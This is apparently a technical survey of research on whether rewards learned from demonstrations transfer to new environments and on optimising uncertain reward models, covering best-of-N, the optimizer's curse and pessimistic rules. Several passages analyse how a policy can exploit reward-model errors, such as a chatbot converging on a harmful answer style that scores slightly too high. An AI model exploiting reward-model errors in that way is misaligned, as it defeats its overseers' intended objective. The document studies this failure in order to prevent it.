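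A reward learned from unlimited noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments still leads to the right behaviour when the environment changes, unless the change makes a formerly impossible transition possible. Demonstrations and comparisons of whole trajectories offer no such guarantee, because they leave more about the reward undetermined. Potential shaping cancels out for one particular γ, and successor-state redistribution preserves averages under one particular set of transition probabilities, so an error that was harmless in the training environment can change the optimal behaviour when γ or those probabilities change.

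## Proofs about reusing a learned reward under changed dynamics

Engineers often train a robot in a simulator and then run it in a building where the floors are more slippery. Skalse and colleagues proved that a reward learned from demonstrations can be arbitrarily wrong after such a change, even with unlimited demonstrations. Later proofs give conditions under which a learned reward does transfer. They assume a narrower class of rewards, and most also require demonstrations from more than one environment.

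### Any value at all

The skidding robot shows how the proof works. In training, it skids one time in ten when it tries to move forward, and the true reward is 0 whether it skids or not. Under successor-state redistribution, a learner can end up with a reward of x for moving and −9x for skidding, for any x, because the average is still 0.9x − 0.1 × 9x = 0. On a floor where the robot skids two times in ten, the average reward for "forward" becomes 0.8x − 0.2 × 9x = −x. Each attempt to move forward then has an average reward of −100 if the learned reward has x = 100, and +100 if it has x = −100.

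The theorem holds in every environment with finitely many states, for any true reward, any training and deployment dynamics, and any assignment of a number to each state-action pair. There is always a reward that fits the training demonstrations exactly as well as the true one, but whose average in deployment equals the assigned number for every pair where the two dynamics differ.

For one state and one action, the reward is a list of numbers, one for each possible next state. Training data determine at most one average of that list, weighted by the training probabilities. The expected reward in deployment is another average of the same list, weighted by the deployment probabilities. Both sets of weights add up to 1, so neither is a multiple of the other unless they are identical. If they differ, then for any number we choose, some list matches the training average and has that number as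 its deployment average. If the dynamics differ for every state and action, the learned reward can therefore make any policy optimal in deployment, including the worst one.

This result applies to all the standard models of demonstrators, but not to comparisons of clips, which avoid redistribution.

The theorem also allows rewards of any size, so even a small change in the dynamics can cause a large error. If the chance of a skid rises only from 10 to 10.1 per cent, the average becomes −0.01x, so an error of 1 per step requires a reward of 100 for moving and −900 for skidding. A learner that considers only small rewards can't make an error that large after such a small change.

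### One number for each state and action

Skalse and colleagues stress that their theorem requires a reward that can depend on the next state, because redistribution is otherwise impossible. Skalse and Abate point out that Ng and Russell's first analysis used rewards that depend only on states, while *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) used rewards that depend on states and actions.

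In a fixed environment, a single reward for each state and action is enough, because it can be the average of the rewards for the different results. In a new environment, that average can be far off. Suppose the owner does mind skids, and each one has a reward of −10. In training, the wheels skid a tenth of the time, so the average reward for "forward" is −1. On a floor where they skid half the time, the true average is −5, but a learner with one number per action still uses −1.

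Potential shaping causes a further problem. Cao and colleagues worked out every state-action reward that fits a given noisy expert. The expert's policy is π(a|s), the probability of action a in state s, and λ measures how noisy the expert is. Pick any number v(s) for each state. Then exactly one reward fits the policy and makes v(s) the expert's expected future return from each state (including a bonus for varied behaviour, which is how this model accounts for noise):

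f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v(s′) under the training dynamics).

The last two terms are potential shaping with −v as the potential, except that they use an average over next states instead of the actual next state. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that shaping on actual transitions cancels under any dynamics. The averaged version assigns a fixed number to each state and action, so it cancels only if the next states have the same probabilities as in training.

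In the two-state world from the previous section, the shaped reward was 0 for staying in A, 18 for moving to B, −1 for staying in B and −20 for moving back. Suppose a learner stores these as rewards for actions, and half of all attempts to leave A fail in the new environment. The learned reward is still 18 for every attempt, including those that fail. An agent needs two attempts on average to reach B, which earn about 36, and it loses only 20 by going back to A. The best policy under the learned reward is therefore to go back to A immediately after every arrival in B. The agent never stays in B, so its true return is 0, when it could have been about 8.2.

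An engineer who lets the reward depend on the next state therefore risks redistribution, and one who doesn't risks averaged shaping.

### A longer horizon

Changing the discount factor can do similar harm, whether or not the reward depends on the next state. For example, an engineer might keep the two-state world as it was in training but raise γ from 0.9 to 0.99 to make an agent plan further ahead.

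| From A, with γ = 0.99 | True return | Return under the shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 |
| Move to B and stay | 0.99 × 100 = 99 | 18 − 99 = −81 |
| Move back and forth | 0 | about −90 |

The agent stays in A and loses 99. At γ = 0.9, the reward of 18 for arriving in B outweighs the later losses of 1 per step, which total 9. At γ = 0.99, those losses total 99. The shaped reward leads to the wrong policy for any γ above 18/19, or about 0.947. At either discount factor, the true best policy is to go to B and stay there, so an agent that copied the expert would have done well.

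### Rewards on states alone

One way to get a reward that transfers is to restrict which rewards the learner can choose from. Requiring the reward to depend only on the state usually rules out shaping. In A, the shaped reward is 0 for staying and 18 for moving, so a learner that gives each state one number can't represent it.

Cao and colleagues found exactly when one noisy expert is enough to determine a state-only reward up to a constant. In a deterministic world, one expert is enough if and only if a chain of links connects all the states, where two states are linked if the agent can choose to go to either from the same state. The two-state world meets this condition because an agent in A can go to either A or B.

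A robot that must move one square at every step on a chessboard fails the test, because it can never choose between a white square and a black one. Adding 10 to the reward for every white square and subtracting 10/γ from the reward for every black one doesn't change its behaviour. But if the robot can stand still in the new environment, the altered reward may lead it to stop on a white square and stay there.

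The state-only restriction can also be false. In the two-state example, staying in B earns 1 and leaving it earns 0, so the true reward depends on the action as well as the state. An observer can detect this because, under a state-only reward, the expert's preference for B over A has to be equally strong in both states, but this expert's preference is stronger by 1 in B. Cao and colleagues proved that a state-only reward exists only if the expert's policy satisfies a system of equations of this kind, and most policies don't.

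### Watching an expert near a deadline

Deadlines can also help the learner infer the reward, even when the reward depends on the action. Cao and colleagues, extending a result by Kim and colleagues, studied an expert who acts for a fixed number of steps and whose reward stays the same. In the two-state world, two steps are enough if the learner knows that the expert earns nothing afterwards.

At the last step, the expert considers only the immediate reward. Under the true reward, both actions in A earn 0, so a noisy expert there stays half the time. Under the shaped reward, the expert would almost always move to B to earn the 18. The expert's behavior at the last step therefore reveals the difference in reward between the two actions in each state, and its behavior one step earlier reveals the difference between being in A and being in B. These three differences determine the four rewards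 up to a constant. This requires the expert to plan for the deadline and the learner to know when it is.

### Two experts and the rank condition

A second expert with the same reward can resolve the ambiguity if the dynamics or the discount factor are different. The formula of Cao and colleagues leaves one unknown number v(s) for each state. Two experts have two sets of unknowns, v₁ and v₂, but both formulas must give the same reward. Setting them equal for each state and action gives

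v₁(s) − γ₁ × (average of v₁(s′)) − v₂(s) + γ₂ × (average of v₂(s′)) = λ log π₂(a|s) − λ log π₁(a|s),

where each average uses that expert's own dynamics. The right-hand side is known from the experts' behaviour.

With n states and k actions, there are nk linear equations and 2n unknowns. Adding a constant to every reward changes neither expert's behaviour, so one unknown always remains and at most 2n − 1 of the equations can be independent. Cao and colleagues proved that two experts are enough under a condition that is equivalent to reaching this maximum but hard to check. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) restated it as a rank condition, which a computer can check directly by counting independent equations, and proved that it is necessary as well as sufficient.

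The two-state world passes the test when the experts differ only in their discount factors. Experts with γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99 both tend to go to B and stay there, whereas under the shaped reward, the expert with γ = 0.99 would prefer A. A world fails the test when its actions have too little influence on what happens next. If staying and moving led to the same states with the same probabilities, we could learn nothing from either expert's behaviour about the value of being in B.

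Rolland and colleagues proved that some rewards stay ambiguous however many experts one watches if the environment has an exogenous variable, one that the agent can't influence, such as the weather or the stock market. An expert may love rain or hate it, but can't do anything about it, so both attitudes lead to the same behaviour. This ambiguity is harmless as long as the variable remains outside the agent's control. Rolland and colleagues therefore also gave a condition for a more modest goal, that any reward consistent with two experts produces the best policy in one particular third environment.

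The rank condition assumes that rewards depend only on states and actions. If rewards can also depend on the next state, two experts are often too few. Each environment determines at most one average of the reward over an action's possible next states, so an action with five possible next states needs at least five environments.

### The negated reward

Cao and colleagues warned that even if the equations are independent, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward when the equations are close to dependent. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, constructed an example in which such errors reverse the sign of the reward.

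Their world has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. Two experts demonstrate under different dynamics:

- For one expert, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75, whatever the expert does.
- For the other, the next state is 0 with probability 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises this probability by a small amount β.

In the 0.75 world, the expert's actions have no effect, so that expert chooses at random under any reward. The other expert has a little influence and uses it to avoid state 0, but this preference barely shows when β is small. A learner could therefore conclude that the reward is −1 in state 1, the opposite of the truth, even though the rank condition holds for every β above 0. That reward fits the first expert perfectly and the second with an error that shrinks with β.

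In a new environment, the agent can choose to remain in state 1 or leave it. An agent trained on the negated reward tries to leave. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report a resulting loss of about 4.81, where earning the reward of 1 at every step would be worth 10.

With unlimited data, the learner would detect the second expert's slight preference and infer the correct sign. But real learners have a finite number of demonstrations, so they can only look for a reward under which the experts are nearly optimal. Many rewards meet that criterion, and the rank condition doesn't limit how much they can differ.

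### Measuring how different two environments are

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replaced the yes-or-no rank condition with an angle. Under given dynamics, some changes to the reward have no effect on the expert's behaviour. These changes form a flat space, like a line or a plane through the origin, with one dimension per state. Each environment has its own such space, and the angle is measured between the spaces of two environments. If a change lies in both spaces, we can't detect it from either expert's behaviour. If it lies in one and close to the other, the evidence against it is weak.

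Principal angles measure how close the two spaces are. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one space and a direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest among directions at right angles to those already used. The first angle is always 0, because both spaces contain the constant change. The second is 0 exactly when the rank condition fails, and in the negated-reward example it is about as small as β.

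Call the second angle θ. If both experts are within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward, an agent trained on that reward loses at most

ε = ε̂ / (C × sin²(θ/2))

under any dynamics whatever, where C is a constant that depends on the problem. Compared with an angle of 90 degrees, the bound is about 66 times as large at 10 degrees and 6,600 times as large at 1 degree.

A guarantee also exists for a single expert, but only for environments similar to the original. Its bound depends on the largest principal angle between the old and new dynamics, and on how far apart two candidate rewards can be. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Skalse and colleagues, because the rewards here are limited in size and don't depend on the next state. Training environments that differ a lot therefore help when a reward must transfer to any environment, while a reward learned in a single environment transfers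 more reliably when the new environment differs little from it.

The large constants in the bound are a serious weakness. For the usual model of a noisy expert, with two actions, γ = 0.9, a noise level of 1 and rewards between −1 and 1, two of the factors in the bound already multiply ε̂ by about two trillion. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and note that their results cover the worst case. The constants also grow as the expert becomes less noisy, which fits the earlier finding that mistakes carry information.

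In the researchers' experiment, the second principal angle was a useful guide to how well the learned reward transferred, although the bound was far too loose to be useful. Two simulated experts crossed a grid, one in a north wind and the other in an east wind. The researchers varied the chance of a gust from 1 to 100 per cent and the number of demonstrations from 1,000 to a million, then tested the learned reward in a south wind and in a windless grid with the controls switched around. When gusts were more likely, the angle was larger and the reward transferred better to both test environments.

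### Choosing where to ask

Demonstrations are harder to obtain than simulated environments, so it makes sense to choose carefully which environments the expert demonstrates in. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) developed a method for making this choice and proved how well the resulting reward transfers. As far as they know, no earlier method for choosing the dynamics had a guarantee on how many demonstrations it needs.

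They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so that only the weights are unknown. Suppose there are two weights, one for driving on rug and one for driving on gravel. Most demonstrations so far were indoors, and the learner has 100 units of information about rug and 1 about gravel. The guarantee then has the form

100 × (error in rug weight)² + 1 × (error in gravel weight)² ≤ β²,

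where β² is a margin that depends on sampling noise (and has nothing to do with the β in other formulas). If β² = 1, the rug weight is off by at most 0.1 and the gravel weight by at most 1. The possible weights form an ellipse that is narrow in one direction and wide in the other. With more features it becomes a confidence ellipsoid. Unlike a single estimate, it records which parts of the reward are still uncertain.

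The learner can now request a demonstration in another house, which would add 4 units of information about rug, or in a garden, which would add 4 about gravel. For each option, it divides the new information in each direction by the information it already has there, and takes the largest ratio. The ratio is 4/100 = 0.04 for the house and 4/1 = 4 for the garden, so it chooses the garden. After ten garden demonstrations, it has 41 units about gravel, and the garden's ratio has fallen to about 0.1.

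The same ratio, multiplied by β², also bounds how much true reward the agent can lose in that environment, up to a constant factor. This is because a wrong gravel weight does the most harm in environments where the expert's behaviour depends strongly on that weight. The learner therefore improves its weakest guarantee on lost reward when it chooses the environment where it has the most left to learn.

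How informative an environment is depends on the reward, which the learner doesn't know yet. The method therefore starts with a warm-up, visiting every available environment in turn until its reward estimate is good enough to guide which one to use next. Villin and colleagues proved that after the warm-up, the worst loss over the available environments falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. Adding environments makes the warm-up longer but doesn't slow the fall in loss that follows.

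For an environment outside the available set, the bound has an extra term that more demonstrations cannot reduce. If none of the available environments has stairs, the demonstrations contain no information about the weight for stairs, so only the assumed limit on the size of the weights constrains it. A robot sent to a house with stairs may then do badly however many demonstrations it has learned from, and only adding an environment with stairs to the training set would help.

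### Results in random worlds and mazes

Villin and colleagues tested the method on randomly generated worlds with 20 states and 5 actions. Each learner learned from 10 sets of dynamics and received 100 demonstrations. The table shows the largest loss of true reward over 1,000 unseen dynamics, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs. In the even training sets, rewards transferred about equally badly between any two of the 10 dynamics, while in the uneven ones some pairs were similar and others very different.

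| Method | Even set | Uneven set |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice without warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design, an earlier active method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each dynamics in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned under one dynamics | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Adversarial imitation under one dynamics | 26.62 | 96.06 |
| Copying the policy under one dynamics | 15.05 | 20.01 |
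| Robust imitation from several dynamics | 4.91 | 24.47 |

In the even sets, most of the gain came from using several dynamics. Visiting them in turn cut the loss from 18.18 to 3.15, and choosing them actively reduced it only a little further. In the uneven sets, the choice of dynamics mattered more, and the loss was about a third lower with the active method without warm-up than with visiting each in turn.

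Under a single dynamics, copying the expert's policy worked better than learning a reward in both kinds of set. Here, only rewards learned from several environments transferred where policies failed, although such transfer was the classic argument for learning rewards.

The second test used sets of 100 mazes with 49 squares each and three goals of unknown value. Active choice without a warm-up did as well with 20 demonstrations as visiting the mazes in turn did with 100. The version with a warm-up needed about 60 demonstrations to catch up with the version without one. The proof requires the warm-up, so its guarantee doesn't cover the version that performed best. Villin and colleagues suspect that active choice covers the unexplored directions early even without a warm-up.

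The method often picked mazes that nobody could solve. When walls block all the goals but leave the rest of the maze open, the expert wanders at random, which shows that all the reachable squares have the same reward. A demonstration can therefore be useful even if the expert never reaches a goal.

### When the new environment is known in advance

Sometimes an engineer has data from the environment where the agent will work, but no expert demonstrations from it. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared two ways of using such data. The modular method learns a reward from the expert, freezes it and then plans in the new environment. The coupled method solves for the reward and the new plan together, which stops small errors in fitting the expert from carrying over directly into the plan. Errors in the estimated dynamics still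 affect the plan.

They tested the coupled and modular methods in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 combinations of treatments, using 2,500 expert episodes from the original environment and 25,000 ordinary ones from the new one. At the lowest noise setting, the coupled method cut the average squared error in the estimated value of each state from 83.4 to 6.7. But regret fell only from 0.171 to 0.168, so the resulting treatment decisions were hardly better. Another version of the coupled method reached the same regret even though its reward was further from the truth than the modular method's, by the researchers' measure, so a more accurate reward in the old environment doesn't necessarily mean a better policy in the new one.

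Where the reward is ambiguous, Hao and colleagues choose it by convention, in this case by setting a reward for giving no treatment. They study only the errors that remain if that convention is right.

### Beyond small worlds

The transfer guarantees for finite data were proved for environments small enough for a computer to list every state. The method of Villin and colleagues has to find a best policy for every set of dynamics it uses, which soon takes a lot of computation. It also assumes that rewards are linear in their features. They suggest using a neural network to learn the features and applying the method only to its last layer, but they haven't tested this.

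The guarantees also assume that the expert is close to optimal and that the learner knows how noisy the expert is. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, and separately Villin and colleagues, show that departures from this model add an error that grows as the expert gets further from optimal. The error should therefore be small when the expert makes small mistakes. A habit that people take into every environment is more worrying, because the learner will keep mistaking it for a preference. In Villin and colleagues' experiments, the expert was a program that followed the assumed model exactly, so we can't tell from the results how well the method would work with people.

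*ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) covers larger environments, including simulated walking robots. Its method learns one representation of the dynamics and another of the goal, so that it can combine them in new pairings. For example, training might include a certain level of friction and a certain target speed, but never both together. The proof that the combined reward works assumes that the two representations separate perfectly.

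The method also needs some expert data from the new environment. HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, reached 95 per cent of the expert's return on the new pairings when the method had a fifth of the states from one expert run there. It reached 53 per cent with a tenth of the states and 27 per cent with a twentieth. With none it reached 4 per cent, and the three rival methods reached at most 6 per cent.

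## Mathematical arguments about optimising an uncertain reward

A learned reward contains errors even when the evidence could in principle determine the true reward, because people answer only a limited number of questions. An agent trained on it searches for high rewards, so it is more likely to end up where the estimate is too high than where it is too low.

### Low average error, high regret

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) ask when a low test error guarantees good behaviour. They measure error as the average gap between the learned and the true reward over the data, as a fraction of the true reward's range. Regret runs from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. They call a data distribution safe if every reward model with an error of at most ε leads to a policy with regret below a limit L.

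One half of their result is reassuring. If every pair of state and action has some chance of appearing in the data, the distribution is safe for a small enough ε. The average error can't approach 0 unless the error on every pair does too. In a post about the paper, Lukas Fluri gives a sufficient condition:

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of returns ÷ range of rewards) × (probability of the rarest pair) × L.

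The range of returns is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the range of rewards, so the factors before the rarest pair's probability multiply to at most 0.71. If that pair makes up a millionth of the data and L is 0.1, the error has to be below about 0.00000007. Fluri and colleagues prove that the bound is tight up to a factor of √2, so this requirement can't be relaxed much.

The other half starts from a fixed ε. Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and one harmful style of answer, with a true reward of 0, makes up a thousandth of a chatbot's data. A reward model that is perfect elsewhere but scores this style slightly above 1 has an average error of about 0.001. An engineer who accepts errors up to 0.01 would accept this model, and a chatbot trained on it would always answer in the harmful style. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a harmful answer with a cat emoji in place of every space.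 In general, a data distribution is unsafe if some policy with regret of at least L stays within pairs that make up less than ε of the data. They call the combination of low error and high regret an error-regret mismatch.

Collecting different data may not help. If there are 200 harmful styles that don't overlap, at least one makes up 0.5% or less of any dataset. More generally, if at least 1/ε bad policies visit separate sets of state-action pairs, no data distribution is safe.

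The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model doesn't remove the problem either. A new model that switches entirely to an answer the starting model gives with probability p incurs a penalty of λ log(1/p), where λ is the penalty's strength. For p = 1/1,000,000 and λ = 0.1, the penalty is about 1.4. If that answer is worthless but the reward model scores it at 3 and all others at 1 or less, the trained model gives it more than 99 per cent of the time. This mistake adds only 0.000003 to the average error, because the starting model rarely gives that answer. Fluri and colleagues proved a general version for language models, with the error measured on predicted choices between answers.

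These worst-case results show that a bad reward model can pass the test, but not that training is likely to produce one. Fluri notes that neural networks usually do better than the worst case, and calls the results weak evidence that current methods aren't ready for high-stakes use. He and his colleagues also found a set of linear inequalities that exactly determine whether a distribution is safe when there is no penalty. But the inequalities depend on the true reward, so an engineer can't check them outside toy problems.

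### The best-looking option

Errors don't have to be unlucky in this way to cause trouble. Suppose N options have the same true value, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Every estimate is right on average, but the highest one isn't. Its expected error is the expected maximum of N standard normal numbers,

N × ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx,

where φ is the normal density and Φ(x) is the probability of a number below x. The result is about 1.54 for N = 10, 2.51 for N = 100 and 3.24 for N = 1,000. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, give 4.86 for a million. They warn against the popular approximation √(2 log N), which gives 2.80 instead of 2.25 for N = 50.

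Economists call a version of this effect in auctions the winner's curse. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, in which the average winning bid was $10.01. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) studied the same effect in decisions based on estimated values. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed in a correction to their simulations that larger differences between the options reduce the disappointment.

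Selection can still be worthwhile. Suppose the true values also vary, with a standard deviation of 1. Estimates then have a standard deviation of √2, and the best of 100 scores about 3.5 above the average option. Half of that is real, so choosing it gains about 1.8 and falls short of the estimate by the same amount. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the general formula, in which the real share is the variance of the true values divided by the variance of the estimates. It also shows that overestimation occurs even with a single option if the agent may reject it. If every proposed change makes things worse by 1 and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1, the changes that look good enough to accept have an average error of 1.53.

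Smith and Winkler's remedy is to use Bayes' rule. If the prior and the error model are correct, a posterior mean remains right on average even after selection, because it is the average true value given the data, and the agent chooses on the basis of those data alone.

This correction can change which option is chosen when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An option with an estimate of 3 and an error standard deviation of 1 has a posterior mean of 1.5, while one with an estimate of 4 and an error standard deviation of 3 has a posterior mean of 0.4. If all the errors are equally large, the correction shrinks every estimate by the same proportion, and the option with the highest estimate still wins. *Valuing Winners* (2026) therefore treats valuing the winner correctly and reducing regret as separate goals, and finds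 that the best correction depends on which goal the decision-maker has.

### When harder selection does harm

Developers of language models often sample N answers and keep the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. Whether a larger N eventually lowers the true reward depends on how errors in the score behave at extreme scores. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyses scores that add an error to a bounded true reward.

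In this example, each option is worth either 0 or 1 with equal probability, and one of them scores 10. For each kind of error, the table gives the probability that this option is worth 1 and what Gui and colleagues proved about best-of-N.

| Error | Chance that the option is worth 1 | True reward as N grows |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | Over 99.9% | Keeps rising towards the maximum |
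| Laplace, scale 1 | 73% | Levels off above the average |
| Student's t, one degree of freedom | 55% | Returns to the average |
| Normal, standard deviation 3 if worth 0 and 1 if worth 1 | Almost 0% | Can end below random choice |

If errors are normally distributed, an error of 10 is far less likely than one of 9, so a score of 10 is strong evidence of a good option. Under Student's t distribution, errors of 9 and 10 are almost equally likely, so the same score is only weak evidence. The last row is the most worrying for learned rewards, because if the reward model is least reliable on bad answers, the highest scores come mostly from bad answers.

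A model's average accuracy is a poor guide to this risk. When the highest-scoring of 64 answers is selected, nearly half of the selected answers come from the top 1 per cent of scores. In the simulations of Gui and colleagues, heavier selection sometimes lowered the true reward even though the score ranked answers with 83 per cent accuracy. But their result for normal errors shows that a point estimate doesn't always fail under harder optimisation, because selection can exaggerate the score while still improving the true reward.

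### What a posterior changes

Suppose an agent has a posterior over reward functions instead of a single estimate, and it maximises expected reward. If it learns nothing more about the reward before it acts, it behaves exactly as if its reward function were the posterior mean.

The proof uses the discounted number of times, d(s,a), that a policy takes action a in state s. This depends on the policy and the dynamics but not on the reward. The policy's return under a candidate reward Rᵢ is the sum of d(s,a) × Rᵢ(s,a) over all states and actions. If candidate i has probability Pᵢ, the expected return is

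Σᵢ Pᵢ Σ d(s,a) Rᵢ(s,a) = Σ d(s,a) [Σᵢ Pᵢ Rᵢ(s,a)].

The bracket contains the posterior mean of the reward, so every policy has the same score under the full posterior as under its mean, and the same policy scores highest. The robot that had watched its owner walk round the rug one time gave probabilities of 0.10, 0.33 and 0.57 to penalties of 0, −1 and −5. It would act as if it were certain that the penalty was the mean of these, about −3.2.

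Suppose a robot can take a path with a known value of 5 or cross unseen ground, which is worth 8 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1. The ground's mean value is 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 10 = 6.2, so to maximise expected reward the robot crosses it, despite a one-in-ten chance of disaster. A robot certain that the ground was worth 6.2 would do the same. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out that planning this way discards the uncertainty they had worked to compute.

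The posterior can still be better than the usual point estimate, the most probable reward, because that reward can differ from the mean. If the bad outcome were −30 instead of −10, the mean would fall to 4.2 and the robot would take the path. A robot that used only the most probable value, 8, would still cross the ground. The robot needs the other candidates to compute the mean, but it can then discard them. The mean doesn't depend on the dynamics, so it also works in a new environment as long as the posterior stays the same.

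An agent that is uncertain about its reward behaves differently from one that optimises the mean reward only if it is averse to risk, gathers information, or expects to learn more later.

### Asking and waiting

Suppose the owner can say for certain whether the ground is good. The robot then crosses if crossing is worth 8 and otherwise takes the path, for an average reward of 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 5 = 7.7. That is 1.5 more than crossing without asking, so even a risk-neutral robot should ask if asking reduces its reward by less than 1.5.

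Asking the owner has value only if the answer can change the robot's decision. If the owner is wrong one time in ten, asking is worth about 1.1. If the owner is wrong four times in ten, asking is worth nothing, because the ground still has a mean of 5.4 after the owner calls it bad, so the robot would cross either way.

*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* extends the argument about means to agents that can't see their true reward and may have to ask people about it. Such an agent can replace the true reward with the reward it expects, given everything it has observed, without changing expected utility. But this expected reward changes with each answer, so a fixed reward for each state no longer describes the agent.

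Waiting can serve the same purpose as asking. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, studied an agent that will learn its true objective later, and showed that its best plan trades off reward under its present, imperfect objective against its ability to achieve a range of future goals. If the owner will describe the ground tomorrow, for example, the robot should wait if the delay reduces its reward by less than 1.5, and shouldn't do anything today that would block the path.

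### Rules for caution

Pessimistic rules score uncertain options below their mean reward. Here r is the uncertain reward, μ is its mean and σ is its standard deviation. For the unseen ground, μ is 6.2 and σ is 5.4. The path's reward has no uncertainty, so the path scores 5 under every rule in the table.

| Rule | Formula | Score of the unseen ground |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, for comparison | μ | 6.2 |
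| Standard deviation penalty | μ − kσ | 0.8 at k = 1 |
| Variance penalty | μ − λσ² | 4.7 at λ = 0.05 |
| Worst case | lowest r among the sampled rewards | −10 if the sample contains it |
| Conditional value at risk | mean of r over the worst share α of the posterior | −1 at α = 0.2 |
| Effective reward | −τ log E[exp(−r/τ)] | 3.9 at τ = 10 |

At these settings, all the pessimistic rules favour the path if the sample used for the worst case includes the bad outcome. The robot avoids the ground for any k above about 0.22, any α below 0.6 and any τ below about 16, so someone still has to choose how cautious it should be.

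The worst-case rule depends heavily on the sample. Ten draws from the posterior miss the bad outcome about 35 per cent of the time, and the robot then sees no danger at all. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered two versions of this rule:

- Over a whole path, the score is minᵢ Σₜ rᵢ(sₜ), so one sampled reward applies to every step.
- Step by step, the score is Σₜ minᵢ rᵢ(sₜ), so a different sampled reward can apply at each step.

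If one sampled reward subtracts 10 for lava and another subtracts 10 for swamp, a path across both loses 10 under the first version and 20 under the second. The second, step-by-step version is more cautious, and it worked better in their gridworld with unexpected lava. They suggest this is because a small sample seldom includes a single reward that penalises every hazard.

Conditional value at risk lies between the mean and the worst case. *Learning to be cautious* uses a related method, k-of-N optimisation, which draws N reward functions and trains the agent on the k under which its current policy does worst.

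The effective reward comes from Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). They imagine an opponent who can shift the posterior towards low rewards, but incurs a penalty of τ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the shifted posterior is from the original. The opponent minimises the mean reward plus this penalty, and the minimum is the formula in the table. With τ = 10, the opponent raises the chance of bad ground from 10 to 40 per cent. This lowers the mean to 0.8, and adding the penalty of 3.1 gives a total of 3.9.

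Several of the other rules are special cases. As τ grows, the penalty for shifting the posterior increases and the effective reward approaches the mean. As τ approaches 0, the effective reward approaches the worst case. If the posterior is normal, the formula reduces to μ − σ²/(2τ), which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2τ). Our posterior isn't normal, and at τ = 0.5 this approximation gives −23, which is below the worst possible value of −10. The exact formula gives −8.8. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the approximation for small ensembles, which contain too little information to estimate more than the mean and variance. With five members, even the variance estimate has a typical error of 71 per cent. For distributions with heavy tails, they suggest conditional value at risk.

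In the same paper, they derive an optimistic rule, τ log E[exp(r/τ)], by treating exp(r/τ) as the probability that an option is optimal and averaging it over the posterior. This rule gives the unseen ground a score of 7.1 at τ = 10, so uncertainty raises the score. Arguing for pessimism therefore requires a further premise, such as an aversion to risk or a suspicion that the posterior is wrong where scores are high.

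### Why caution helps against overrating

Caution helps when a reward model's errors could go in either direction. Suppose each option's true reward lies within a known margin of its estimate. An agent that picks the option with the highest estimate can lose, relative to the best option, as much as the sum of the two options' margins. The chosen option's margin may be very large, because picking the highest estimate tends to select rare answers whose scores are far too high.

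Now suppose the agent subtracts the margin from each estimate to get a lower bound on each option's true value, then picks the option with the highest bound. That option is worth at least its own bound, which is at least as high as the best option's bound. The best option's bound is at most twice its margin below its true value. The agent therefore loses at most twice the best option's margin, however wrong the estimates for other options are. The data have to cover good behaviour well, but not every form of bad behaviour, so this method would avoid the mismatch that Fluri and colleagues describe.

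This guarantee depends on the margins containing the true reward. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) estimate the margins by training a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. They then subtract a multiple of this network's prediction error, which is large on unusual answers, from the score. In a simplified linear setting, they prove that this method beats best-of-N by an amount that grows at least in proportion to √(log N), though they acknowledge that the proof needs strong assumptions.

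*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that best-of-N can have higher regret than the lowest achievable, and gives a pessimistic method that achieves that minimum and doesn't get worse as N grows. The method keeps the distribution of chosen answers close to the original model's. Yu and colleagues object that this penalises all unfamiliar answers alike, including better ones, and they report that accuracy falls less at large N with their own penalty.

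### Compared with what?

A pessimistic score depends on where each candidate reward function sets its zero, which comparisons can't determine because they give only differences in reward. Suppose one candidate's reward for every option is raised by the same amount. An agent that maximises the mean still makes the same choice, because every option's mean rises equally, but the pessimistic rules in the table can change theirs.

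| | Path | Unseen ground |
|---|---|---|
| First candidate (probability 0.9) | 5 | 8 |
| Second candidate (probability 0.1) | 5 | −10 |
| Second candidate plus 20 | 25 | 10 |

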